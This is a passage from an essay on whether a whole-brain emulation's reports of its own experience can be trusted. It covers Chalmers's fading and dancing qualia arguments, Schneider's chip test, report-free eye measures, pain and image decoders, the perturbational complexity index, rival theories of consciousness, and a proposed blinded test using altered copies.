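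Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial. A critic of the vagueness claim can say that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there is not, and that a case in between is hard to imagine. Mogensen answers that minds evolved gradually from single cells, and that a sharp first moment of experience seems incredible. Rejecting holism is the more promising reply, since it requires no assumptions about silicon, but Chalmers largely accepts holism. One common reason for rejecting it is the theory that activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. On that theory, people may have experiences that introspection never reaches, so rejecting holism for this reason weakens step 6.

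Chalmers calls his case a plausibility argument and says that an opponent can still disagree by accepting that Joe is mistaken. If Chalmers is right, the daughter only needs to establish that the emulation works as her mother's brain did, and the emulation's own statement is useful only as evidence of that. If Mogensen's biological theorist is right, she could establish this and still have a copy with no experience.

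Chalmers extends the argument from brains made of chips to a case in which tiny people replace the neurons and then take over one another's jobs, until one worker does everything and keeps a written record of each component's state. This resembles a computer that updates one model neuron after another from values in its memory. He thinks such a system would have experience as long as the records preserved the original pattern of cause and effect. Someone who doubts that a program has that pattern could accept the argument for chips wired like neurons and still reject it for the teacher's emulation.

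### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not rule out a copy whose experiences are as rich as the original's but of a different kind. Suppose that the copy has the experience of blue wherever the original has the experience of red. The beings in between might then have intermediate colours, and none of them would be wrong to say that their experience was vivid. Chalmers's other argument deals with this possibility:

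1. Suppose that a person experiences red when looking at an apple and that the silicon copy experiences blue.
2. Divide the series between them into ten equal parts. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least two neighbours must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their brains.
3. Take the tenth that is neural in one neighbour and silicon in the other. Install the silicon version in the first neighbour's head as a spare, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
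4. Flipping the switch turns the first neighbour into a being like the second, so the apple changes from red to blue (or whatever the second neighbour sees). Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours dance.
5. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the person shows no surprise and does not judge that anything has changed.
6. A rational person who is paying full attention could hardly miss such a change. So the copy's experience was not different in the first place.

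Chalmers imagines doing this experiment on himself and says there would be no point, because "we know what the result will be". He would report an unchanging red. He adds that this would make him more convinced of his principle. But he would give the same report whether or not the colours he experienced changed, so by the reasoning in the table above, the report should not change his confidence. The support for his principle comes from step 6, which he could believe without the surgery.

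Chalmers acknowledges that his argument allows very small differences in colour experience, since ten unnoticeable steps could add up to one such difference. It also does not show that a copy running much faster or slower than the brain has the same experiences, because its circuits could not simply take over from living ones. An emulation might well run at a different speed. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could change the quality of experience when nothing else could, but he does not claim to have ruled this out.

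van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that a change of experience is not the same as an experience of change. They call the person with his own visual cortex CarboBob, and the same person with the silicon one SiliBob. When the switch flips, SiliBob takes over from CarboBob. CarboBob saw red and SiliBob sees blue, so there has been a change, but it does not follow that either of them experiences it.

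To notice the change, SiliBob would have to remember seeing red. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that people recall a sight by partly reactivating the mechanisms that produced it, and SiliBob's are now silicon, so he remembers the apple he saw a moment ago as blue. The teacher missed the change in her sage-green door for the same reason, but her brain's responses had shifted, so a technician with old recordings could have found the change. No recording of SiliBob's behaviour or signals would reveal his.

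Van Heuveln and colleagues also suggest a version in which each flip destroys the entire brain and creates a new one from the other material. It seems obvious that the new brain would not notice a difference, since it was never the old brain. Chalmers had already limited the swap to about a tenth of the brain for this reason, and concedes that replacing half might create a new person, whose failure to notice would not be odd. His limit is a good answer to the whole-brain version but a much weaker answer to the point about memory, since the replaced tenth could include the circuits that rebuild the memory of red. Chalmers would need to show that some trace of the earlier experience survives outside those circuits, and that the person could compare it with the present experience.

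The objection about memory does not work against the fading argument, because Joe's mistake is about a headache he has now. Mogensen notes that Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two but has since changed his mind.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a real experiment along these lines. In her example, set in 2045, surgeons replace one part of a patient's ageing brain with a microchip while the patient is awake and attending to their own experience. If part of the visual field disappears, the patient will probably notice and say so, and the surgeons can stop. If engineers fail for years to make a chip that preserves experience, that is a reason to think the chip's material is unsuitable. If patients lose nothing, the material can support experience, at least within a brain organised like ours.

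Schneider, unlike Chalmers, thinks that brain chips will probably not be exact functional copies of the tissue they replace. A patient's report could therefore differ after the operation, but the test's likelihood ratio can differ from 1 only where the chip works differently from the tissue. A patient who complains of a gap in the visual field must be getting different signals from the new chip than from the old tissue. The complaint is good evidence of a functional fault, but much weaker evidence about whether a chip without the fault would support experience.

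Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test cannot persuade the people for whom she designed it. She distrusts what a fully replaced brain says about its own consciousness, which is why she wants a test, but she trusts what the patient says along the way. Udell and Schwitzgebel set out what three kinds of people should think:

- Someone who is already confident that silicon can support experience has no need of the test.
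- A sceptic who thinks that introspection cannot be wrong will say that an unconscious copy does not introspect at all, and merely produces sentences that sound like introspection. This sceptic should also doubt whether a patient with many chips is really introspecting.
- A sceptic who thinks that introspection can be wrong will say that the copy may introspect and get the answer wrong. So may the patient, at any stage.

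They illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple model of the brain. Suppose that people introspect through a module that queries other regions and uses the replies to judge what they are experiencing. Region B normally produces the feeling of thirst. Surgeons suppress it and connect a chip that has the same inputs and outputs. When the module queries region B, it receives the usual reply, and the patient carefully and sincerely concludes that they still feel thirsty. They would do so whether the chip supported the feeling of thirst or only sent the signal that normally goes with it.

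Real introspection is surely messier, but Udell and Schwitzgebel expect the same difficulty with any realistic model, since a good chip is designed to send the rest of the brain the signals it normally receives. Schneider had anticipated chips that falsely signal experience, which she called "sham qualia chips". She argued that building them would take so much extra effort that the public would know about them, except in a dictatorship run by unconscious beings. In the thirst example, however, the engineers only tried to make the chip do the same job as region B, with no intent to deceive.

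Schneider's best defence is that nearly all the brain is still living tissue after the first few operations, so if experience were going to disappear, some of it might go early, while the patient's judgement was still trustworthy. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that it would go early, or that the patient would notice if it did. Replacing the brain slowly may even make a loss harder to notice, as with the gradual yellowing of the eye's lens over decades.

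They do think the test could have a narrower use. Two systems can behave alike but be arranged differently inside, for example if one sends signals only forwards where the brain sends them back and forth. On some theories of consciousness, such differences are crucial. Fitting the parts into a working brain one at a time might expose a mismatch that would be hard to detect in a complete emulation, because each new part would have to work with the living tissue around it. For the teacher's family, this would be a check on whether the emulation technology works as the brain does. The family could not run the test on her, since the scan destroyed her brain, and tests on volunteers with chips would support her emulation only to the extent that it shared the chips' design.

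### An artificial hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed testing whether an artificial hemisphere supports experience by connecting it to a living one. Surgeons would separate a person's two hemispheres and connect one of them to the artificial hemisphere through links that imitate the natural fibres between the two. The living hemisphere would handle one half of the visual field and the artificial hemisphere the other. If the person then saw a single, complete visual field, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere supported experience of its own.

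He relies on the fact that the fibres between the hemispheres do not carry a full copy of the picture. The living hemisphere could not easily produce the missing half by itself, so if the person experiences that half, the artificial hemisphere must be contributing the experience. The advantages over the chip test are that the prediction is clear and that a whole living hemisphere judges the result.

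The person's report is still open to the objection about the introspection module. Suppose the living hemisphere controls speech. If the artificial hemisphere is a functional copy of the missing one, it sends the same signals across the links, and the person says "I can see everything" whether or not the artificial hemisphere has experience. Watanabe could answer that the test is for the person undergoing it, who would not have to rely on anyone's report. But afterwards that person would have the same beliefs and memories in either case.

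A report of a complete visual field might be too weak a test of Watanabe's artificial hemisphere. Pinto's split-brain patients could report on both halves of the field even though the main connection between their hemispheres had been cut. Watanabe would do better to require accurate comparisons of objects across the midline, which those patients could not make. Such comparisons would show that the two hemispheres were exchanging detailed information. To conclude that the artificial hemisphere has experience, he would still need something like Chalmers's claim that a conscious, rational person could hardly be wrong about half of what they see.

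### When a system says that it is not conscious

The functional copies discussed so far all claim to be conscious. Kim (2025), in *The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports*, argues that a denial would be a different kind of evidence. The paper is about chatbots that say they are not conscious, but Kim states the argument for any system that can report on conscious states.

Let *C*(*x*) mean that system *x* has conscious experience, and *J*(*x*) that *x* can make a valid judgement about whether it does. A valid judgement is one that is true and rests on direct access to the relevant information. Kim starts from two principles:

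- If *J*(*x*), then *x* has direct first-person access to its experience.
- If *x* has such access, then *C*(*x*).

It follows that *J*(*x*) implies *C*(*x*), so an unconscious system can never validly judge its own consciousness. Suppose a system says "I am not conscious" and the statement comes from a valid judgement. The system is then not conscious, because the judgement is true, but it is also conscious, because it could make a valid judgement. Kim concludes from this contradiction that no denial can ever come from a valid self-judgement. The statement "I am conscious" leads to no such contradiction. It may come from a valid judgement or from imitation or training, and we cannot tell which from the words alone.

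The proof is correct if one accepts the principles, and it applies to emulations as much as to chatbots. But the result is nearly true by definition, because Kim counts a judgement as valid only if it rests on direct access. An unconscious machine might study its own design, apply the correct theory of consciousness and infer that it had no experience. Kim would not count this correct conclusion as a valid self-judgement.

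Kim also infers that a denial is no evidence that a system lacks consciousness, but this does not follow. Nobody answering their own door can truthfully say "I am not at home", but a recording of those words on an answering machine is good evidence that nobody is in. The strength of the evidence depends on how often unconscious systems deny being conscious compared with conscious ones. If unconscious emulations did so a hundred times as often, a denial would be strong evidence that an emulation lacked consciousness, even though no denial ever came from a valid self-judgement.

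Only a conscious copy's "I am conscious" can come from a valid judgement. But functional copies say it equally often whether or not they are conscious, and the same is true of denials. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for either statement, and the daughter cannot tell from the words which kind of copy she is hearing.

Kim's result also does not extend to the judgements "I feel the same" and "I feel different". A conscious person can validly make either one, and someone who has changed can still notice the change.

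If the emulated teacher did say "I am not conscious", the most likely explanation would be a copying error. Living people hardly ever say this, although patients with Cotard's syndrome, a rare delusion, may insist that they are dead or do not exist. So the statement would be far more probable from an emulation that worked differently from her brain than from a functional copy. The main exception would be a functional copy of someone who had always believed that no computer could be conscious, if the copy learned that it was running on a computer.

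## Checks of inner states that do not use the emulation's word

The emulated teacher's family may want evidence that does not depend on what she says. Researchers can learn something about what living people see and feel from their reflexes, pupils and brain activity, and they could look for the same signs in an emulation. But somebody first had to find out what each sign means, usually by asking people. For example, researchers learned that pupils are wider when someone sees black than when they see white, even in constant light, by filming volunteers' eyes while the volunteers said which they saw.

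A check that ignores the emulation's word therefore usually depends on someone else's reports. Copying errors could not have altered reports the teacher gave before the scan, because her living brain produced them. Other volunteers' reports are equally safe from copying errors, but what is true of the volunteers may not be true of her. Only the emulation's reports come from mechanisms that the copying may have damaged. The teacher's family would therefore want baseline recordings, which are data on her brain activity, responses and reports collected before the scan.

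Most of these checks examine how the emulation works, so they could expose an altered emulation. They cannot show whether a perfect functional copy has experience, because such a copy would pass them either way.

### Reflexes that follow what a person sees

A report-free measure is a sign of a mental state that researchers record without asking the subject. Many of these measures use binocular rivalry. If one eye views a face and the other a house, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend. The pictures stay the same while the experience changes, so anything that changes in step with the experience could be a sign of it.

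When the two pictures are stripes moving in opposite directions, the eyes drift slowly after the stripes that the person currently sees and then jerk back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. In *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), Duman, Ehmann and colleagues describe how Stefan Frässle and colleagues used this reflex in 2014. They first confirmed that the eye movements matched what people said they saw. They then scanned people's brains during rivalry, sometimes asking for reports and sometimes letting them just watch, and used the eye movements to tell when the view had switched. Some frontal lobe activity that accompanied switches disappeared when people only watched, so Frässle and colleagues concluded that it came from introspection and reporting. Tsuchiya and colleagues argued more generally in *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) that asking for reports had biased the search for the brain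 activity behind consciousness.

The teacher's family would use the method more simply, to find out what she sees without asking her. Her eyes might supply detail that a button press leaves out. According to *Perceptual Rivalry* (2011), the reflexes show that one view gives way to the other gradually. People are also unlikely to be faking these reflexes. In *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception*, researchers used people's eyes to infer what they saw in an ambiguous moving pattern, and had not told them that the eyes carried this information.

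Eye signals can also help show whether someone noticed a faint picture. In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues, 2022), participants were shown faces so faint that they noticed only about half of them. They had to report faces in some parts of the screen and could ignore the rest. When they noticed a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more, and they made fewer microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements. A program used these signals to sort the unreported faces into seen and unseen. The eye signals for reported and unreported faces then looked alike, partly because the program had used those signals to sort the unreported faces. Brain recordings are better evidence that the sorting worked. About a fifth of a second after a face appeared, the electrical response at the scalp was stronger for seen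 faces than for unseen ones, whether or not people had to report them.

Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested such signals in people whose own reports might be unreliable. They studied eight people with brain damage that had left them blind in part of their visual field. Four often reported something when an image appeared there, such as a sense of movement without any vision, and the other four rarely did. Eye signals agreed with these reports in seven of the eight. The exception was a 72-year-old woman who reported an image only about a dozen times, as a faint shadow or a red tint, although her eyes responded to the images. The study could not determine whether she had experiences that she did not report or her eyes responded to images that she never experienced.

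The emulated teacher's family would face the same difficulty if her simulated eyes followed stripes moving left while she said they were moving right. They would know that something had gone wrong between her sight and her speech, as doctors did with a patient who claimed to see but did not blink at an approaching object. They would not know which of the two signs matched her experience, and they would also have to rule out a fault in the simulated eye muscles.

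### What a reflex can miss

Reflexes can follow processing that never becomes conscious. In 2016, Morten Overgaard and Peter Fazekas asked whether report-free methods also pick up the stages of processing that come before awareness. Fruit flies show rivalry too, and in people it can occur between patterns that they can't see at all. Eye movements can also contradict what a person experiences. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* explains that when one eye is shown stripes moving horizontally and the other is shown stripes moving vertically, the eyes move in the average of the two directions, although the person sees only one of them.

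The same study found that the reflex followed perception in people with Parkinson's disease when the stripes moved in opposite directions, so a moderate shortage of dopamine need not break the link. But *Neither the number of feature dimensions nor their task relevance necessarily affect*, a paper on the grouping of images between the eyes, reports a 2026 experiment that found no clear trace of the reflex, although the researchers had expected to see it. Pupil responses also depend on the task. *The pupil response to perceptual switches* reports that the pupil widened after a switch that mattered to the task and narrowed after one that people could ignore. A technician might therefore mistake an emulation who no longer cares about switches for one who no longer notices them.

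In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, the philosopher Ned Block (2019) makes a different objection, that removing the report does not remove the thoughts that go with it. A bored monkey that watches stripes for hours may think about their upward movement as well as see it, and electrodes in its frontal lobes may then pick up the thought. Block recommends an experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues in which each eye saw a field of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the dots in both eyes were the same colour, people could not tell a perceptual switch between the eyes from an ordinary change of direction. They presumably had no particular thoughts about the switches, and brain scans showed no frontal response to the switches.

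Duman and colleagues reply that people with nothing to do start to daydream, so a scan taken without reports may show a wandering mind. They also agree with Ian Phillips and Jorge Morales's criticism of Block's remedy. Even if the dots show that frontal areas do not start the switches, those areas may still take part in the experience.

Most of this dispute is about where in the brain experience arises, which would worry the teacher's daughter only if the frontal part of the model were faulty. She might then want to know whether her mother could still consciously see while the reflexes carried on. Phillips, in *Methodological Puzzle of Consciousness*, explains why experiments like Frässle's cannot tell her. Frässle compared rivalry with a replay, in which the pictures on the screen actually alternated, and subtracted one set of brain activity from the other. If frontal activity is necessary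 for any conscious seeing, it is present in both conditions and the subtraction removes it. According to Phillips, researchers do not know whether consciousness requires thought-like processing, and "we do not know how to find out".

### Perceptual signatures

People differ in how they see the same display, and some of these differences are stable enough to help identify a person. In binocular rivalry, where each eye is shown a different image, some people's perception switches between the images several times as often as other people's. In a large 2010 twin study, Steven Miller and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in this rate to genes. Researchers can measure the rate without asking people what they see. In *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability*, the switch rates estimated from 24 people's eye movements agreed closely,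 though not perfectly, with the rates from their button presses.

A technician could film the teacher's eyes before the scan and the emulation's simulated eyes afterwards, then compare their rates of eye movement. This comparison uses nobody's reports. Reports are needed only to interpret the eye movements as a record of what she saw, and those reports came from other volunteers.

The switch rate would be a useful test because it depends on settings that a connectome does not supply. Block notes that in the usual explanation, two groups of neurons represent the two pictures and inhibit each other. Random noise lets one group win, the winner gradually tires, and the other takes over. The rate depends on how strongly the groups inhibit each other, how fast they tire and how noisy they are. Brain chemistry also affects it. Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and lorazepam, a sedative that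 strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signal, both slow the switching. An emulation with a perfect wiring diagram and the wrong chemical settings could well switch at the wrong speed. If the emulation runs faster or slower than a living brain, the technician has to count the switches per simulated minute.

The strength of the evidence would depend on how much the rate varies. Suppose that before the scan the teacher averaged 20 switches a minute, and that her daily rates were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that altered emulations of her would have the same average but a standard deviation of 6. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured an altered emulation. A rate of 21 would then be about 2.7 times as likely from a faithful emulation as from an altered one, which would raise the daughter's probability that the emulation is faithful from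 0.5 to 0.73. A rate of 26 would be about 18 times as likely from an altered emulation, and would lower her probability from 0.5 to about 0.05. As with the reports "same" and "different", the result that suggests a fault is more informative.

Her state of mind could cause a false alarm. *Perceptual Rivalry* notes that people switch more slowly when they pay less attention to the display, and that concentrating on one picture makes it last longer. An emulated person may be preoccupied in her first week. The technician could reduce this problem by testing her on several days and recording the original on some bad days as well as good ones.

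The size of a visual illusion is another possible signature. A circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than the same circle surrounded by small ones, and people differ in how much smaller. In 2011 Samuel Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that the effect tended to be stronger in people whose primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process sight, had less surface area. To measure the illusion, the technician would ask the teacher to adjust one circle until it looked the same size as another. This does use her response, but she only has to compare two circles in front of her, not remember how circles used to look. An emulation eager to reassure her family would not know which setting to choose.

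Later research by Aline Cretenoud and colleagues found that the size of a given illusion is fairly stable in each person, but the sizes of different illusions are only weakly related. Testing ten illusions would therefore describe the teacher's vision in far more detail than testing one. Even ten matches would be little reassurance about her patience with children, since an emulation could reproduce her vision correctly and still get her patience wrong.

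### Decoders trained before the scan

A decoder is a program that learns which patterns of brain activity go with which experiences. To build one for the teacher, researchers would spend many hours before the scan showing her pictures, asking her to imagine others, and warming her arm until it hurt a little. She would rate what she felt while they recorded her brain activity. They would train the program on most of these sessions, test it on the rest, and then stop adjusting it. After the scan, the emulation would receive the same pictures and the same warmth through its simulated senses, and the program would estimate from the model's activity what she was experiencing.

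The best-known decoder for pain comes from a 2013 study by Tor Wager and colleagues of brain scans from 114 people. The decoder, a pattern of brain activity, distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity in people whose data had not been used to build it. It was therefore about 13 times as likely to indicate pain during painful heat as during warmth. That likelihood ratio is far higher than the illustrative 1.19 for "I feel the same".

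Pain that would worry a doctor often lasts longer. A 2023 study by Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues followed four people with chronic pain who had electrodes in their brains for months. The patients rated their pain several times a day, and decoders trained on each patient's ratings could predict whether that patient's pain was high or low. A baseline recording for an emulation would look much like this, but surgeons do not normally implant electrodes in healthy people. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review, explains that such electrodes record activity in much finer detail in space and time than scanners outside the head.

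Image decoders do better with what people see than with what they imagine. In a 2024 study by Naoko Koide-Majima and colleagues, a program reconstructed pictures from brain scans. The reconstructions resembled the right picture more than a wrong one 90.7% of the time for pictures people had seen and 75.6% of the time for pictures they had imagined, where guessing would give 50%. Tests with imagined pictures also rely implicitly on testimony, because researchers have to trust that people imagined the pictures they were told to.

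How well a decoder transfers to another brain depends on what it decodes. Wager's pain pattern worked in new people without any adjustment. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues built a decoder that turned brain scans into a rough paraphrase of the story a person was hearing, but it did barely better than chance on anyone other than the person it was trained on. Newer methods transfer better by first aligning the two people's brain activity. In 2024, Paul Scotti and colleagues trained a decoder on seven people to reconstruct the pictures they were looking at. It then needed only an hour of scans from an eighth person to produce good reconstructions, while earlier decoders needed dozens of hours.

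However, aligning the decoder to the emulation would defeat the purpose of the test. If the teacher's emulation had the shifted sense of colour, an adjusted decoder would learn to call the shifted response to her front door "sage green", and the results would no longer show the error. The decoder has to stay as it was when the original trained it, so that any fall in accuracy counts as a warning.

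Most of these decoders would also be hard to apply to an emulation because they read functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow, and an emulation has no blood. Linssen and Koene mention blood-flow regulation as something builders might reasonably leave out. Engineers would then have to calculate what a scanner would have shown if the model had been a living brain. If they got that calculation wrong, a faithful emulation could fail the test. Decoders that read individual neurons would avoid this step, provided the builders could find the same neurons in the scan used to make the emulation.

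Suppose everything worked and the decoder indicated strong pain while the emulation said that she felt fine. This alone would not show that her report was wrong, because decoders and sincere reports disagree in healthy people too. In 2018, Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues combined data from 603 people in 20 placebo studies. People who received a placebo reported moderately less pain, while Wager's pattern hardly changed. Perhaps the placebo eased their pain through brain processes that the pattern does not capture, or perhaps it mainly changed how they described it. The same two explanations would be possible for the emulation, although the teacher's own decoder could help narrow them down. If her reports and her decoder had agreed closely for months before the scan and disagreed from the first day after it, something must have changed in the copying.

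Even a decoder that reads the emulated teacher's activity perfectly may find more than she experiences. Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao showed monkeys a face in one eye and a taco in the other, and inferred which one each monkey saw by tracking its eyes as they followed a small cross. Cells in a part of the brain that recognises objects responded to the picture the monkey saw, but the researchers could also decode the unseen picture from the same cells. A decoder could likewise find a face in the teacher's activity that she never saw.

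### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index helps doctors judge whether a patient who cannot speak or move is conscious, without needing the patient's cooperation. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into the brain, and electrodes record how the disturbance spreads. A computer turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros showing which places were active at which moments, then compresses the grid, much as software shrinks a file. The index runs from 0 to 1. In dreamless sleep, the response stays local or spreads as one uniform wave, so the compressed grid is short and the index is low. In a waking brain, different areas respond in different ways and influence one another, so the compressed grid is longer and the index is higher.

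Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold for the index in 2016. They tested 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate, in states that included wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers chose the value that best fitted these people, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat lower. They then tested 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and 36 scored above the threshold. So did nine of 43 patients who showed no such signs. Doctors need the index for patients like these nine, but they cannot confirm whether the nine were conscious.

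The threshold is based on what the 150 people reported. Those who were awake could answer at once, while those who had been asleep or under anaesthesia said afterwards whether they had experienced anything. If someone had dreamed and forgotten it, the researchers would have counted a conscious state as an unconscious one.

Applying a pulse to an emulation would be easy, and engineers could calculate what electrodes on the scalp would have recorded. Linssen and Koene include the complexity of a network's response among the tests that builders should consider. This test could expose a serious fault, such as coarse time steps that make neurons fire together in large groups, because the response would probably become more uniform and the index would fall. But a high score would not show what she was experiencing. The teacher's brain would have scored well above 0.31 whether she was delighted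 or furious, and an emulation with none of her patience would score just as well.

### Theories that disagree about the same emulation

A theory of consciousness might show which features of a brain matter for consciousness, and engineers could then check the emulation for those features. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel observes that there is no consensus on any measure that definitively shows whether consciousness is present. The theories also disagree about emulations.

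According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the frontal lobes broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, where it can guide speech, memory and decisions. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, and the main seat of human consciousness should be towards the back of the brain.

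Supporters of integrated information theory and workspace theory agreed in advance on what each predicted, and the Cogitate Consortium tested the predictions on 256 people. Participants looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged both theories. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of frontal activity when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Frontal areas also carried less information about some features of the pictures than workspace theory implied. Some results fitted each theory, and neither side abandoned its theory.

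The theories have opposite implications for the emulated teacher. According to workspace theory, she is conscious of what she sees if the model broadcasts it to the circuits for speech, memory and decisions as her brain did, whatever computer runs the model. An engineer could check for this broadcast by tracing signals through the model.

According to integrated information theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on its hardware, because the theory measures causes in the physical system and ignores the program's description of them. If two of the teacher's neurons excited each other, each physically acted on the other through a synapse. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which a processor fetches, updates and stores before moving on to the next neuron. The two sets of numbers never act on each other directly. The theory applies to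 the computer's transistors and wires, and in an ordinary processor each of these depends on only a few others at a time. On this theory, the machine as a whole would have almost no consciousness, however faithfully it reproduced her behaviour.

The same model might be conscious on neuromorphic hardware, where every model neuron is a physical circuit with its own connections to other circuits. Schwitzgebel points out that the theory may therefore be unusually liberal about machine consciousness, since engineers could easily design a system with an arbitrarily high degree of it. If the theory is right, an emulation could lose or gain consciousness by moving from one computer to another, without any change in what it says. The reflexes, signatures, decoders and complexity index would all give the same readings before and after the move, because they depend on the model's activity.

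The daughter could easily ask which kind of computer her mother runs on, but it is hard to decide how much the answer matters. Many researchers reject the theory, and in 2023 more than a hundred signed a letter that called it pseudoscience. Its supporters answer that it has made testable predictions. But all the evidence for it comes from living brains, so none of it tests the theory's claims about computers. This remains a weakness even if every prediction about human brains turns out to be right.

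### Reading every variable

An emulation's activity would be far easier to study than a living brain's. Engineers could record every model neuron at every moment, save the model's whole state and run the same minute again. Linssen and Koene expect that outsiders could look into an emulated person's memories and experiences fairly easily, which they treat as a threat to privacy. In the same paper, they acknowledge that nobody can yet read the meaning of neurons' spikes in general. Both claims can be true, because engineers would have all the data first and might learn to interpret it only much later.

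A complete recording would improve some of the earlier checks. Engineers could read the commands to the eye muscles instead of filming the simulated eyes. They could also see whether signals from a simulated burn reached the parts of the model that respond to pain in living people. If the signals stopped at a missing connection, they would have found a fault that the emulated teacher might never mention.

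The recording alone would not show what any of this felt like. Without reports, even a complete recording would be like a dictionary of an unknown language written entirely in that language. We cannot tell from a neuron firing 30 times in a second whether the person feels pain, sees colour or feels joy. People learned which experiences go with which activity by comparing brain activity with reports, which *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 review, describes as our best access to a person's conscious states.

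More data can even make mistakes easier. Block warns that the brain is so interconnected that a sufficiently sensitive method might decode anything from anywhere in it. With every variable in the emulation available, a program could probably find traces of the colour of the front door in circuits that have nothing to do with seeing it. Finding information in the model therefore does not show that the emulated person experiences it (Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup 2021, *Finding the neural correlates of consciousness will not solve all our problems*).

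The family could still compare the emulation with the baseline recordings of the original person's brain. If its responses to a hundred pictures matched the recordings, they would have good evidence that it processed those pictures as she did. To infer that it also felt as she did, they would need only the modest assumption that systems that work alike in the relevant respects also feel alike, and no theory of how activity becomes experience. Chalmers defends this assumption, but integrated information theory implies that it is false for ordinary computers.

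### What the baseline leaves out

A check can only compare the emulation with what somebody recorded. A few dozen hours in a laboratory would cover pictures, sounds, warmth and mild pain quite well, because researchers can produce these on demand and repeat them. They cannot do this with the teacher's forty years of affection for her daughter, or her dread on a Sunday evening before school. They might record her brain while she looked at family photographs and rated her feelings, but a decoder trained on these ratings would give much less certain results than one trained on ratings of heat. For such feelings, her relatives' observations might still be better evidence, despite the weaknesses of informants.

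The original's reports could also be wrong. If she always called her anxiety tiredness, the decoder would learn to label it as tiredness, and would make the same mistake with a perfectly faithful emulation. Researchers can limit this problem by asking mainly about present sensations, such as how hot something feels, which people tend to report more reliably.

The recordings may also be out of date by the time the teacher dies. She might make them at seventy and die at seventy-eight, after a small stroke and the loss of her husband. A faithful emulation would match her as she was at death, so it could differ from the recordings for reasons unrelated to the scan. Repeating the recordings every year would help, but her last illness might prevent the final session, which matters most.

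Some of an emulated person's states may have no counterpart in any baseline. She might feel something strange when her simulated stomach sends no signals for a week, or when engineers restart her from a saved file. A decoder can choose only among the experiences it has learned, so it might label the feeling as mild nausea or detect nothing. No earlier report would describe the feeling, because nobody would have had it before, so the family would have to ask her.

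## Measuring how reliable the emulation's reports are

Engineers could copy the teacher's model, damage some copies by a known amount, and ask all the copies whether they had changed. They could then count how often the damaged and undamaged copies say "I feel the same", instead of assuming the figures as the first worked example did. Neurologists studying how often stroke patients overlook a paralysed arm have less control, because they have to wait for strokes and no two strokes do the same damage.

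Nobody has a human emulation to try this on, so the design below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts on language models.

### Altered and unaltered copies

Suppose engineers make 200 copies of the teacher's model before it has ever run, and a computer picks 100 of them at random for alteration. The alterations should imitate faults that scanning and modelling could produce. In different copies, the engineers would delete a share of the synapses, weaken the effect of dopamine, lengthen the time step or sever the fibres that cross one section of cortex. Each kind of alteration should come in several sizes, up to the largest that leaves speech intact. The test should exclude copies that can't hold a conversation, because the builders would notice that fault without asking the copy about it.

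Engineers should make most of the alterations before the copy first runs, because a copying error would be there from the moment she woke. If they weakened her dopamine signaling while she was talking, she could compare her mood with how she had felt a minute earlier, much as cataract patients notice a bluer world just after surgery. Some alterations should also distort a feeling and the memory of it equally, since she is probably least able to notice errors of that kind.

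Neither the copies nor the people who question them should know which copies the engineers altered. An interviewer who knew might press an altered copy harder or imagine a hesitation. Someone outside the company could keep the list of altered copies until the interviews are over. Every copy should also get the same briefing, for example that engineers altered about half of the copies, because participants in the choice blindness experiments reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

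*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) assembled a set of controls for language models that would suit this test well. In sham runs, the experimenter follows the whole procedure but changes nothing. Other runs contain random changes that are as disruptive as the planned ones, to test whether the subject notices a particular change or only general damage. Self-reports show inside knowledge only if they are more accurate than the guesses of an observer who sees only the subject's visible output.

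The teacher's daughter could be that observer, watching a recording of each copy in ordinary conversation and saying whether her mother seemed different. If she did better than the copies, the family would know to rely on her judgement. The test would also measure her error rate, whereas most personality studies assume that informants are right. It would be cruel to ask her to watch a hundred recordings of subtly altered versions of her mother, so an old friend might be a better choice.

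Identical copies of a program that receive the same inputs and the same random numbers give the same answer, so a hundred of their reports would count as one report. The engineers would need to vary the random noise, the wording of the questions and the exact places they altered.

### Sensitivity and the readiness to speak up

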